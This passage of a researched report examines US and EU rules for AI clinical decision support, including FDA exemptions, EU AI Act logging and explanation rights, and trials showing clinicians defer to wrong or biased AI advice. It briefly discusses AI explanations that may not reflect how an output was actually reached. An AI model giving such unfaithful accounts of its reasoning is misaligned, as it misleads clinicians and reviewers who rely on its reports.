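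The limit makes more sense in its new place. Congress required that the software be intended to enable independent review, and a clinician can't do that review without enough time. A critic could reply that the criterion concerns the supplier's intent, and that a program can explain its grounds clearly even if the clinician is in a hurry. But the same criterion also requires that the supplier not intend her to rely primarily on the advice, and it's hard to see what else she would rely on if she must act before she can check it.

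The FDA's guidance describes the agency's current thinking and isn't binding. A supplier may take another approach, but it must still satisfy the statute, and a supplier that misjudges what the statute requires could end up selling an unauthorised device. It can reduce that risk by asking the FDA first, through a formal request about whether its product is a device or a meeting to discuss how the criteria apply.

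### What changes when the tool is a device

The FDA addresses the duties of device suppliers in other documents, including draft guidance on AI-enabled device software published in January 2025. The draft recommended that suppliers describe the model and its data, report its performance across patient groups, explain its limits to users and plan how to monitor its performance after release. It included a sample model card, a short standard summary of what a model is for and how well it works. The FDA issues drafts for comment, so a supplier should check for a final version before relying on this one.

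Binding regulations much older than language models require manufacturers and hospitals to report harm from medical devices. A manufacturer that learns its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury generally has to tell the FDA within 30 calendar days. The same applies to a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

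The manufacturer must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause. The regulations don't require it to keep a reasoning trace for every recommendation. But if a sepsis alarm failed to sound and the manufacturer had kept neither the inputs nor the software version, it would have little to investigate.

These duties do not apply to exempt software, because it isn't a device. If a slow program that explains its advice well contributes to a patient's death, these regulations do not require anyone to tell the FDA. The exemption relies on clinicians to catch bad advice before it causes harm, and the Kenyan trial gives some reason to doubt that they will respond well. A hospital that buys exempt software would be wise to require incident reporting in the contract.

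### The disclosure rule that is about to end

Another federal rule, which is about to end, requires suppliers to describe their predictive tools, including those used for urgent decisions. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies medical record software. Certification is voluntary, but MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency* reports that certified products support care at more than 96% of hospitals.

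Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give its users 31 "source attributes". They include who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and monitoring, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. The duty applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, so a product a hospital bought separately could fall outside it.

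In December 2025, the ONC proposed removing these requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, but the final rule, issued on 26 October 2026, removed only 14, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The final rule did end the AI disclosure requirements, known as "model cards", according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, with a few amendments following on 1 January 2027.

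Clinical utility is a poor measure of the disclosures' value to hospitals and reviewers. A hospital choosing a product has time to read about its training data, and so does a reviewer trying to work out why a tool keeps missing sepsis in one group of patients. The ONC may be right that few bedside clinicians benefited, since a doctor responding to a sepsis alert is unlikely to open a link about training data.

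The disclosures described the model in general, so they couldn't explain why it gave no alert for a particular patient. A reviewer needs the audit log for that. A hospital that still wants the general information can copy the 31 attributes into its purchase contract, which can also cover products outside the certification programme.

### Does the FDA require explainable AI?

The FDA's decision support guidance contains no general requirement that AI be explainable, despite common claims that the agency requires it. Image-analysis software has been sold as a regulated device for many years, although nobody can follow its calculations by hand. Even a simple early warning score that anyone can recalculate would probably be a device if a hospital used it to trigger an alarm for a patient who was deteriorating fast.

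The claim is closer to the truth for software whose supplier wants an exemption from device regulation, because that supplier has a strong reason to show the basis for the software's recommendations. A footnote in the guidance requires that such software "be explained" to the clinician so that she can review its basis independently. The mammogram program failed to qualify for the exemption partly because it didn't reveal the key variables behind its recommendation.

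But the FDA doesn't ask that supplier to prove the explanation is faithful. In the amoxicillin example, the stated basis for the advice was the recorded allergy. The clinician could independently review that basis and find it sound without learning that a dosing error had triggered the alert.

The FDA's recommendations for independent review don't include having the supplier keep a record of what the tool showed the clinician. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, separately requires audit controls on systems that hold electronic patient data, but those controls don't have to record the reasons for a model's output. A tool could therefore meet the independent-review criterion during the appointment and leave nothing to examine if the patient brings a malpractice claim two years later.

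## What EU rules ask of medical AI

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will require most medical AI to keep automatic logs, a requirement absent from the FDA's guidance on decision support. But the Act will not require a reasoning trace, or an account of why a system gave a particular piece of advice. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, and most of the parts that matter for medicine do not apply yet.

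### How medical AI becomes high-risk

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most medical AI because of device law. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside assessment before sale. A notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check devices, carries out the assessment.

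The relevant device law is the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR); a separate regulation covers laboratory tests. The MDR sorts devices by risk into classes from I (lowest) to III (highest). Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, and in class III if the resulting decision could cause death. A notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above.

In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of national representatives, and the AI Act's board issued joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the two laws fit together. MDCG (2025) confirms that devices in class IIa and above meet the Act's conditions for high-risk systems and that ordinary class I devices do not. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, including decision support, will be high-risk. Alerts that only follow rules written by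 people, such as Penda's old decision trees, generally fall outside the Act because it doesn't count them as AI.

EU rules would probably classify both a penicillin warning and a sepsis alarm as high-risk if a language model produced them, and a clearer explanation wouldn't change that. Unlike US rules, EU rules don't consider whether the clinician has time to check the advice.

Hospitals that build their own tools are an exception. Under certain conditions, the MDR lets a hospital make a device for its own patients without review by a notified body, so MDCG does not treat such a device as high-risk under Article 6(1). A hospital that trains its own sepsis model may therefore have no duty under the Act to log what the model does. The two bodies have promised further guidance.

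For everyone else, the Act applies on top of the MDR. The MDR already requires manufacturers to produce clinical evidence that their software is safe and works as intended. The Act adds rules on training data, logs, transparency and human oversight. A manufacturer can cover both laws in one technical file, and the notified body checks compliance with both in one assessment.

A system can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list of stand-alone uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. The list includes emergency patient triage but not diagnosis or treatment.

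The duties start later than the Act first provided, because the EU has already postponed them once. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems on the stand-alone list, instead of 2 August 2026;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, instead of 2 August 2027.

The EU gave late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as its reasons for the delay. A system already on the market by the date the rules apply to it stays exempt until the supplier significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A supplier that replaces its underlying language model every few months could lose the exemption quickly if a new model counts as a significant change.

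### What the logs have to contain

The Act divides duties between the provider, which places an AI system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In medicine the deployer is usually a hospital or clinic.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires providers to build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has substantially changed, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

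Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The article has no such list for medical AI, so it doesn't expressly require a hospital's log to include the patient data, the advice or any reasoning.

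A regulator could argue that the log must show what went into the system and what came out, because nobody can identify a risky situation without knowing both. That seems the better reading, though a supplier might argue that in the amoxicillin example it is enough to log the time of the alert, the software version and the clinician's click. With only those records, the hospital could not replay the case and discover that the dose had triggered the alert. A buyer would be safer specifying the log's contents in the contract than waiting for a standard to settle the point.

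Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both apply only to logs under the organisation's control, so a hospital using a product that runs entirely on the supplier's servers may have none to keep. Other EU or national law can change the period, and data-protection law may favour deleting patient data sooner.

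Six months is short for medicine, where a patient may bring a claim years later, including under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but this describes the system in general. A court could therefore have a full description of how the software was built and no record of what it advised. National rules on medical records may fill the gap. German law, for example, requires doctors to keep a patient's record for ten years after treatment ends, although an AI system's log may not count as part of that record.

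### Output a clinician can interpret

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. If a sepsis tool displays 0.8, the clinician has to know whether that means an 80% chance of sepsis and over what period. The supplier can meet this requirement by explaining the score once in the instructions, without saying why a particular patient scored 0.8.

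The instructions must also cover accuracy, known risks and the data the system needs. Where applicable, they must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" allow for systems without that ability.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) calls explainability a binding obligation and says deployers must be able to understand how a system reaches its outputs. Its guidance isn't legally binding, but a notified body that followed it could ask a supplier for more than good instructions for use. The guidance doesn't require a reasoning trace or a separate explanation of each output, and it doesn't specify how to test whether an explanation reflects how the system actually reached its output.

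Many medical products use a language model made by another company. Article 25 requires the product's provider and the model company to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act does not expressly require a trace, so a model company that hides its traces could argue that it need not hand them over.

### Human oversight and automation bias

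Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it properly. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

Making clinicians aware of automation bias is probably a weak remedy. The article doesn't require the provider to show that this awareness helps them catch more errors. MDCG describes oversight as part of risk management, in which a manufacturer first designs out the danger, then adds protection such as alarms, and only then supplies safety information. By that ranking, a warning about automation bias is the last resort. In the same guidance, MDCG recognises that intervention can itself be dangerous. For example, a highly autonomous surgical device should not let someone interrupt a critical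 step if that would leave the patient at risk.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention time. A hospital could appoint a well-trained doctor who has ten seconds to judge each alarm, and the Act does not make clear whether that is enough. US rules, by contrast, treat software for such urgent decisions differently from software for less urgent ones.

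The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include "timing or latency errors" among the malfunctions that can make an AI component relevant to safety. The other examples include wrong outputs and loss of service, but not a failure to give reasons for an output. The draft therefore puts more pressure on manufacturers to make a system answer on time than to make it leave a record for a reviewer.

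### When a patient can ask for an explanation

Article 86 gives patients a right to an explanation, but only for systems on the stand-alone list. The European Commission's *Article 86* limits the right to decisions that the deployer makes on the basis of the system's output and that have legal or similarly significant effects which the patient considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. For such decisions, the deployer must explain the system's role and the decision's main elements.

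Patients usually can't use this right when an AI system misses their cancer on a scan, because diagnostic devices are not on the list, but they may be able to when software places them too low in an emergency department queue. The high-risk examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include software that prioritises emergency patients without making a clinical assessment, and a chatbot that judges how urgently someone in a mental health crisis needs help.

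The rules are less clear when triage software makes a clinical assessment and is therefore also a medical device. The European Commission's draft guidelines would classify it under Article 6(1) if it meets that article's conditions, and under the stand-alone list only if it doesn't. On that reading, a hospital would have to give an explanation for a simple program that sorts the queue but not for a more sophisticated one that assesses the patient, which is hard to defend.

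The law firm Osborne Clarke reads the draft differently. In its *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), both routes apply to such a tool at once. The Digital Omnibus gives this view some support, because it refers to systems that fall under both device law and the list. For those systems, it specifies only that providers should follow the device assessment procedure, and it doesn't remove the patient's right to an explanation. This seems the better reading, but the guidelines are still a draft and no court has ruled on the question.

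| Tool | Why it is high-risk | Main duties start | Explanation under Article 86? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray software that a hospital buys | Device needing a notified body | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Software that orders an emergency queue without assessing patients | On the stand-alone list | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Triage software that is also a device needing a notified body | Device, and perhaps the list too | 2 August 2028, or earlier if the list applies | Disputed |
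| Diagnostic model that a hospital builds for itself | Usually not high-risk | None of the high-risk duties | No |
| Triage model that a hospital builds for itself | Probably on the stand-alone list | 2 December 2027 | Probably |

Patients probably can't rely on the right in Article 86 yet. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules that make a listed system high-risk begin only on 2 December 2027, so until then the right may not apply to any system. The exemption for older, unchanged systems may delay it further.

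Suppose triage software gives a man with chest pain a low priority, a nurse accepts it, and he waits three hours while having a heart attack. If he asked, the hospital would have to tell him that software suggested the priority, that the nurse accepted it, and which symptoms and measurements the decision rested on. The hospital can prepare this answer days later, so the duty adds no latency. But it will need a record of the inputs, the output and the nurse's response, and because Article 86 sets no deadline for his request, the log may already have been deleted if he asks after seven months.

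He might also want to know which measurement led the software to rank him so low. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. If so, telling him only that software took part would not be enough, and the hospital might need a replay to find out which measurement mattered.

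### The EU Court's ruling on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a separate, older right to an explanation, which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted generously in 2025. AlgoSoc points out that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR right does not.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a phone company refused a woman a mobile contract worth about €10 a month after an automated check found her credit too poor. On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

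The words "actually applied" bring EU law close to requiring a faithful explanation, since a plausible account of reasoning the software did not follow would not meet that standard. The ruling also suggests that a hospital can't satisfy the duty to explain by handing a patient a 2,000-token trace. The Court's suggestion is close to replaying the decision with one item changed.

A company can't refuse a person's request for information simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. This may matter for suppliers that withhold reasoning traces.

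The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Most decision support falls outside it because a clinician makes the decision. Software that changes a patient's blood-pressure dose without anyone's approval would probably fall inside. Triage software is a less certain case. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), a credit case, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else draws strongly on it. If nurses accept nearly every ranking the software suggests, a patient could argue that the ranking is also an automated decision.

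A doctor ordinarily considers the output of a diagnostic device and then decides, and in that case neither right usually applies. The patient can still ask the doctor to explain the output, but the doctor may not know why the software gave it.

### Reporting harm

When medical AI injures someone, device law will continue to govern most of the reporting. Article 73 of the AI Act normally requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and a death within 10. But according to the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers of AI medical devices report under the Act only for breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

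If a triage device consistently gave one ethnic group lower priority than equally ill patients from other groups, its provider might have to report that under the AI Act. If the device failed to recognise a heart attack and the patient died, the provider would report the death under the MDR, which has the same 15-day and 10-day reporting limits as the AI Act.

Hospitals have a shorter deadline. As deployers, they must inform the provider "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance (Taylor Wessing, 2025). That leaves little time to find the relevant log, so a hospital needs to know in advance who can retrieve it.

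Both laws then require the provider to investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the cause. This helps preserve the software version needed for a replay. But the rule binds only the provider, so a separate company that owns the underlying language model could still retire it. The written agreement under Article 25 is a good place to prohibit this.

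### The proposal to make device law the main framework

Many of these duties could change before they apply to devices. The European Commission (2025) has proposed a revision of the MDR that would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Taylor Wessing, device law would become the main framework and the Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

Trade associations such as MedTech Europe and BVMed want a single route to market. They argue that manufacturers otherwise face two sets of requirements for risk management, documentation and monitoring. In *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), the lawyer Nils Lölfing compares the plan with the EU's existing rules for cars and machinery, where each sector's own law includes the AI requirements.

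The European Parliament tried to do this for all product laws during the Omnibus negotiations. The final text did it only for machinery (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

The objection to moving medical devices out of the AI Act's main regime is that device law doesn't yet contain all of the Act's requirements. MDCG notes that the MDR does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The MDR's traceability rules cover a device's path through the supply chain, whereas Article 12 of the AI Act covers logging of what the software did in use. If legislators made the move without copying Article 12 into device law, the logging duty would disappear.

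For machinery, the European Union instructed the Commission to carry over the requirements on logs, transparency and oversight, along with the provider's duties to keep logs and report incidents. The instruction doesn't include Article 26 or Article 86. If device law followed the same pattern, hospitals could lose their duty to keep logs and appoint trained overseers, and patients assessed by triage devices could lose any right to an explanation under the Act.

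The Commission already has a narrower way to deal with duplication between the Act and device law. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where device law can replace some of the Act's requirements because it protects people at least as well. This power covers Articles 12, 13, 14 and 19, but not 26, 73 or 86. Industry has a good case for relief on risk management and paperwork, where the two laws overlap heavily, but a much weaker one on logs, because the MDR has no equivalent to Article 12.

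## What to show the clinician

In most experiments, showing the reasons beside a decision support system's advice, which is the usual proposal, hasn't helped clinicians spot bad recommendations. Reasons tend to make advice more persuasive whether it is right or wrong, and clinicians who reject wrong advice seem to rely mainly on their own view of the patient. Showing a few facts that the clinician can check will probably protect patients better than showing a longer argument for the software's answer.

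### Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

Wrong advice can mislead even very experienced clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers invented the suggestions and chose the error rate, so these figures show how people respond to bad advice, not how often a real product would mislead them.

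The best-known test of whether explanations prevent this is a 2023 trial in JAMA by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues. They asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease in nine written cases. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

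Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a normal model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided baseline. Predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. *From model failure to system harm* adds that explanations gave no significant protection against the biased models. The explanations should have made the fault fairly easy to see. For example, University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that looked at low bone density in patients over 80, which is not a sign of pneumonia.

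Heat maps, which colour the areas of an image that most influenced the model, have added little even when the AI's advice was sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

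Language models give their reasons in sentences that a doctor can dispute, but they write wrong advice just as fluently. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, researchers gave 44 doctors six written cases and let them consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered evaluating its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors with error-free advice, a gap of 14.0 points after adjustment. Because the group given flawed advice also had sound advice on three cases, its loss on the other three was probably larger than the average suggests. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of doctors in both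 groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

That trial shows the harm from fluent wrong advice, but it didn't compare advice with and without reasons. An experiment with 46 physicians came closer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. The researchers then looked at questions on which the physician and the model had disagreed:

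| Situation | Without a supporting citation | With a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong: physician adopts the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Model wrong, physician right: physician keeps her own answer | 92% | 35% |

In both situations, physicians were much more willing to follow the model when a citation supported its answer. The researchers did not add citations at random, so answers with and without a supporting citation may have differed in other ways. Still, a doctor who treats a citation as proof can easily miss that the source doesn't fit her patient. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), an earlier study by Umerenkov and colleagues similarly found that a language model's explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

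Experience helps clinicians resist wrong AI advice in some tasks. A study of skin disease in Nature Medicine in August 2026 compared primary care doctors with people who had no medical training. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that when the AI was wrong, a language model's explanations reduced accuracy the most, by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction, with no explanation. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate, and correct ones did not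 significantly improve their accuracy compared with no explanation.

The strongest evidence for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases with scans to 101 US radiologists. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation scored 12.2 points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those with the short answer.

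Some of the gain from step-by-step explanations came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote step by step and in 75% when it gave a short answer. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every answer format or wrong in every one, the step-by-step explanation had no significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference.

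The step-by-step explanation doesn't seem to have helped radiologists reject wrong diagnoses much either. They followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time with the explanation and 25% to 31% of the time with the short answer. They followed correct advice somewhat more often with the explanation, which probably accounts for more of its benefit. When the first choice on the ranked list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, perhaps because a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

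Other favourable results come from experiments that never tested wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, included only cases in which the advice was correct. Anything that made the advice more persuasive would have improved accuracy in that study, so a hospital can't use the result to predict whether its clinicians will catch the system's mistakes.

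### How intensive care doctors caught unsafe doses

Doctors can very reliably reject bad advice when it is plainly wrong and they have already made up their minds. The evidence comes from Imperial College London research on drug doses for sepsis, where doctors have to decide how much fluid and how much vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a first experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients on a computer. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no extra information, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's dose, or an AI's dose with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most. The AI's dose shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour. Adding the explanation did not increase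 the shift, which averaged 85 ml an hour. The experiment measured how far the advice influenced doctors, not whether it made them more accurate, because nobody knows the ideal dose for such patients.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, then tested 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor worked through six scenarios, assessing the patient and choosing a dose before seeing the AI's dose, which was unsafe in two of the six. The doctors then prescribed again and said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its dose automatically. They stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% counting requests for a senior opinion. When the nurse argued with them, they changed their dose only 5% of the time.

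Explanations don't seem to have been the reason. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded where 19 of these doctors looked. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all the additional looks went to the recommended dose, and few went to the four explanations beside it. Festor and colleagues found that the doctors didn't return to the chart or the monitor either. The doctors had probably seen that the dose was far from their own and needed no further argument.

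These were good conditions for catching a mistake. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors knew that nobody had tested the AI on live patients, and they had no deadline. They also stopped 29% of the safe doses, which would waste a lot of good advice. In harder cases, a doctor's own judgement is a weaker check. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested 228 physicians on complex sepsis cases. Without AI, they chose the best treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). A doctor who misses the best treatment about half the time can't reliably recognise bad advice by comparing it with her own plan.

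### What explanations cost in time

Explanations have added little time in several experiments, perhaps because clinicians don't read them closely. In the 2023 dosing experiment, doctors spent 79 seconds on a case with the AI's dose alone, 83 seconds with the dose and an explanation, and 83 seconds with no advice. The differences were not significant.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found much the same with ultrasound. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated foetal age from 65 images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with images the model had learned from. The model's estimate reduced the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. The explanation reduced it further to 14.3, but not significantly. Each image took 17.2 seconds without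 the explanation and 19.6 with it, which was also not a significant difference.

Averages hid large differences between participants. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate with the explanations. Nicolson and colleagues did not find that a clinician's age, experience or attitude to AI predicted who would benefit.

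The format of an explanation can have a greater effect on how long clinicians take. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 22 clinicians diagnose lung disease with a conversational AI that presented its explanations in four formats. The clinicians first had up to 90 seconds to read the case, and the times below cover only the stage with the AI.

| Format | Time per case | Workload score (lower is easier) | Trust (out of 5) | Correct diagnoses |
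|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 88.2 s | 7.34 | 3.02 | 96.8% |
| Highlighted text | 91.7 s | 7.92 | 4.17 | 96.4% |
| Decision tree | 93.0 s | 6.87 | 4.05 | 97.3% |
| Flowchart | 105.7 s | 8.35 | 3.53 | 95.5% |

Chu and colleagues found that the explanation's format significantly affected time, workload and trust, but they detected no effect on accuracy. With the decision tree, clinicians took 79 seconds when the AI made few mistakes and 107 when it made more, presumably because they checked it more carefully. The times differed much less with the table, at 85 and 91 seconds. Every clinician had an explanation in every case, so the experiment can't show how much time they would have saved without one.

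Longer explanations will take more time if people do read them. The step-by-step texts that Spitzer and colleagues used averaged 189 words, or 47 seconds of reading at 240 words a minute, while the short answers averaged 63 words, or 16 seconds. *AI Consilium* also mentions a randomised trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but needed more time.

Experiments with ten or twenty people are too small to show that an explanation adds no time or does no harm. In the ultrasound study, the published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval for the time difference of about 9 seconds saved to about 14 seconds lost. Fourteen extra seconds would be far too long for a clinician who has only five seconds to read a warning before signing a prescription. In the lung study, the percentages imply only about 31 wrong answers in 880 diagnoses, between 6 and 10 for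 each format, so a 50% increase in errors with one format could have gone unnoticed. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their eye-tracking study had too few doctors to rule out a real difference in attention to the explanations.

### What happens under time pressure

Clinicians rely more on advice when they are short of time. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. The experts judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round.

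Researchers often measure reliance by how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40% and she settles on 30%, she has given the AI's estimate a weight of 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, the same as her own. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always falls between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a small but significant increase.

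In 38 of 560 estimates, about 7%, an expert who had been right alone went wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the level of tumour cells that a common genetic test needs. Half of these reversals (19) occurred under time pressure, so the countdown didn't make them more frequent. But the final estimates in these cases missed the truth by an average of 27.8 percentage points under pressure, compared with 19.4 without it.

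The AI turned 29 wrong answers into right ones but turned more right answers into wrong ones, although it brought estimates closer to the truth on average. Some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people don't give identical estimates two weeks apart. With 19 cases on each side, the study could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 10%.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the same experiment to study anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on it less. Other research on time pressure has had mixed results, and Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation less when rushed.

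Time pressure also weakens the judgement clinicians need to catch errors. *The PERFORM Study* tested obstetrics and gynaecology trainees without AI help, and their accuracy fell from 73.2% to 49.6% under a time limit. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, an experiment outside medicine, people with the least time changed their decision after seeing an automated aid's answer in 17.7% of trials, compared with 14.8% for those with the most time.

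Together, these experiments are stronger evidence than the aeronautics paper the FDA cites for its claim that urgency worsens automation bias, though the effects are modest. A ten-second countdown is also artificial. In a real laboratory, the pressure comes from a long queue of specimens, and nobody has shown that people respond to both in the same way.

### What clinicians ask for and what changes their decisions

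Clinicians generally say they want explanations. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care units about a tool that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. The clinicians valued explanations that were clear, plausible and useful for deciding what to do, especially when the patient was complex or the situation unfamiliar. Some thought junior staff needed explanations most. Rahman and colleagues concluded that explanations matter for winning trust at first and become less important as people get to know a tool.

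The interviewers also showed the clinicians two explanations of the same correct alert, produced by different methods, that named different causes. This didn't worry the clinicians much, provided the alert was accurate. That attitude is sensible for someone deciding whether to go and see the patient, but poor for a reviewer, because at least one of the explanations could be misleading about why the alert sounded.

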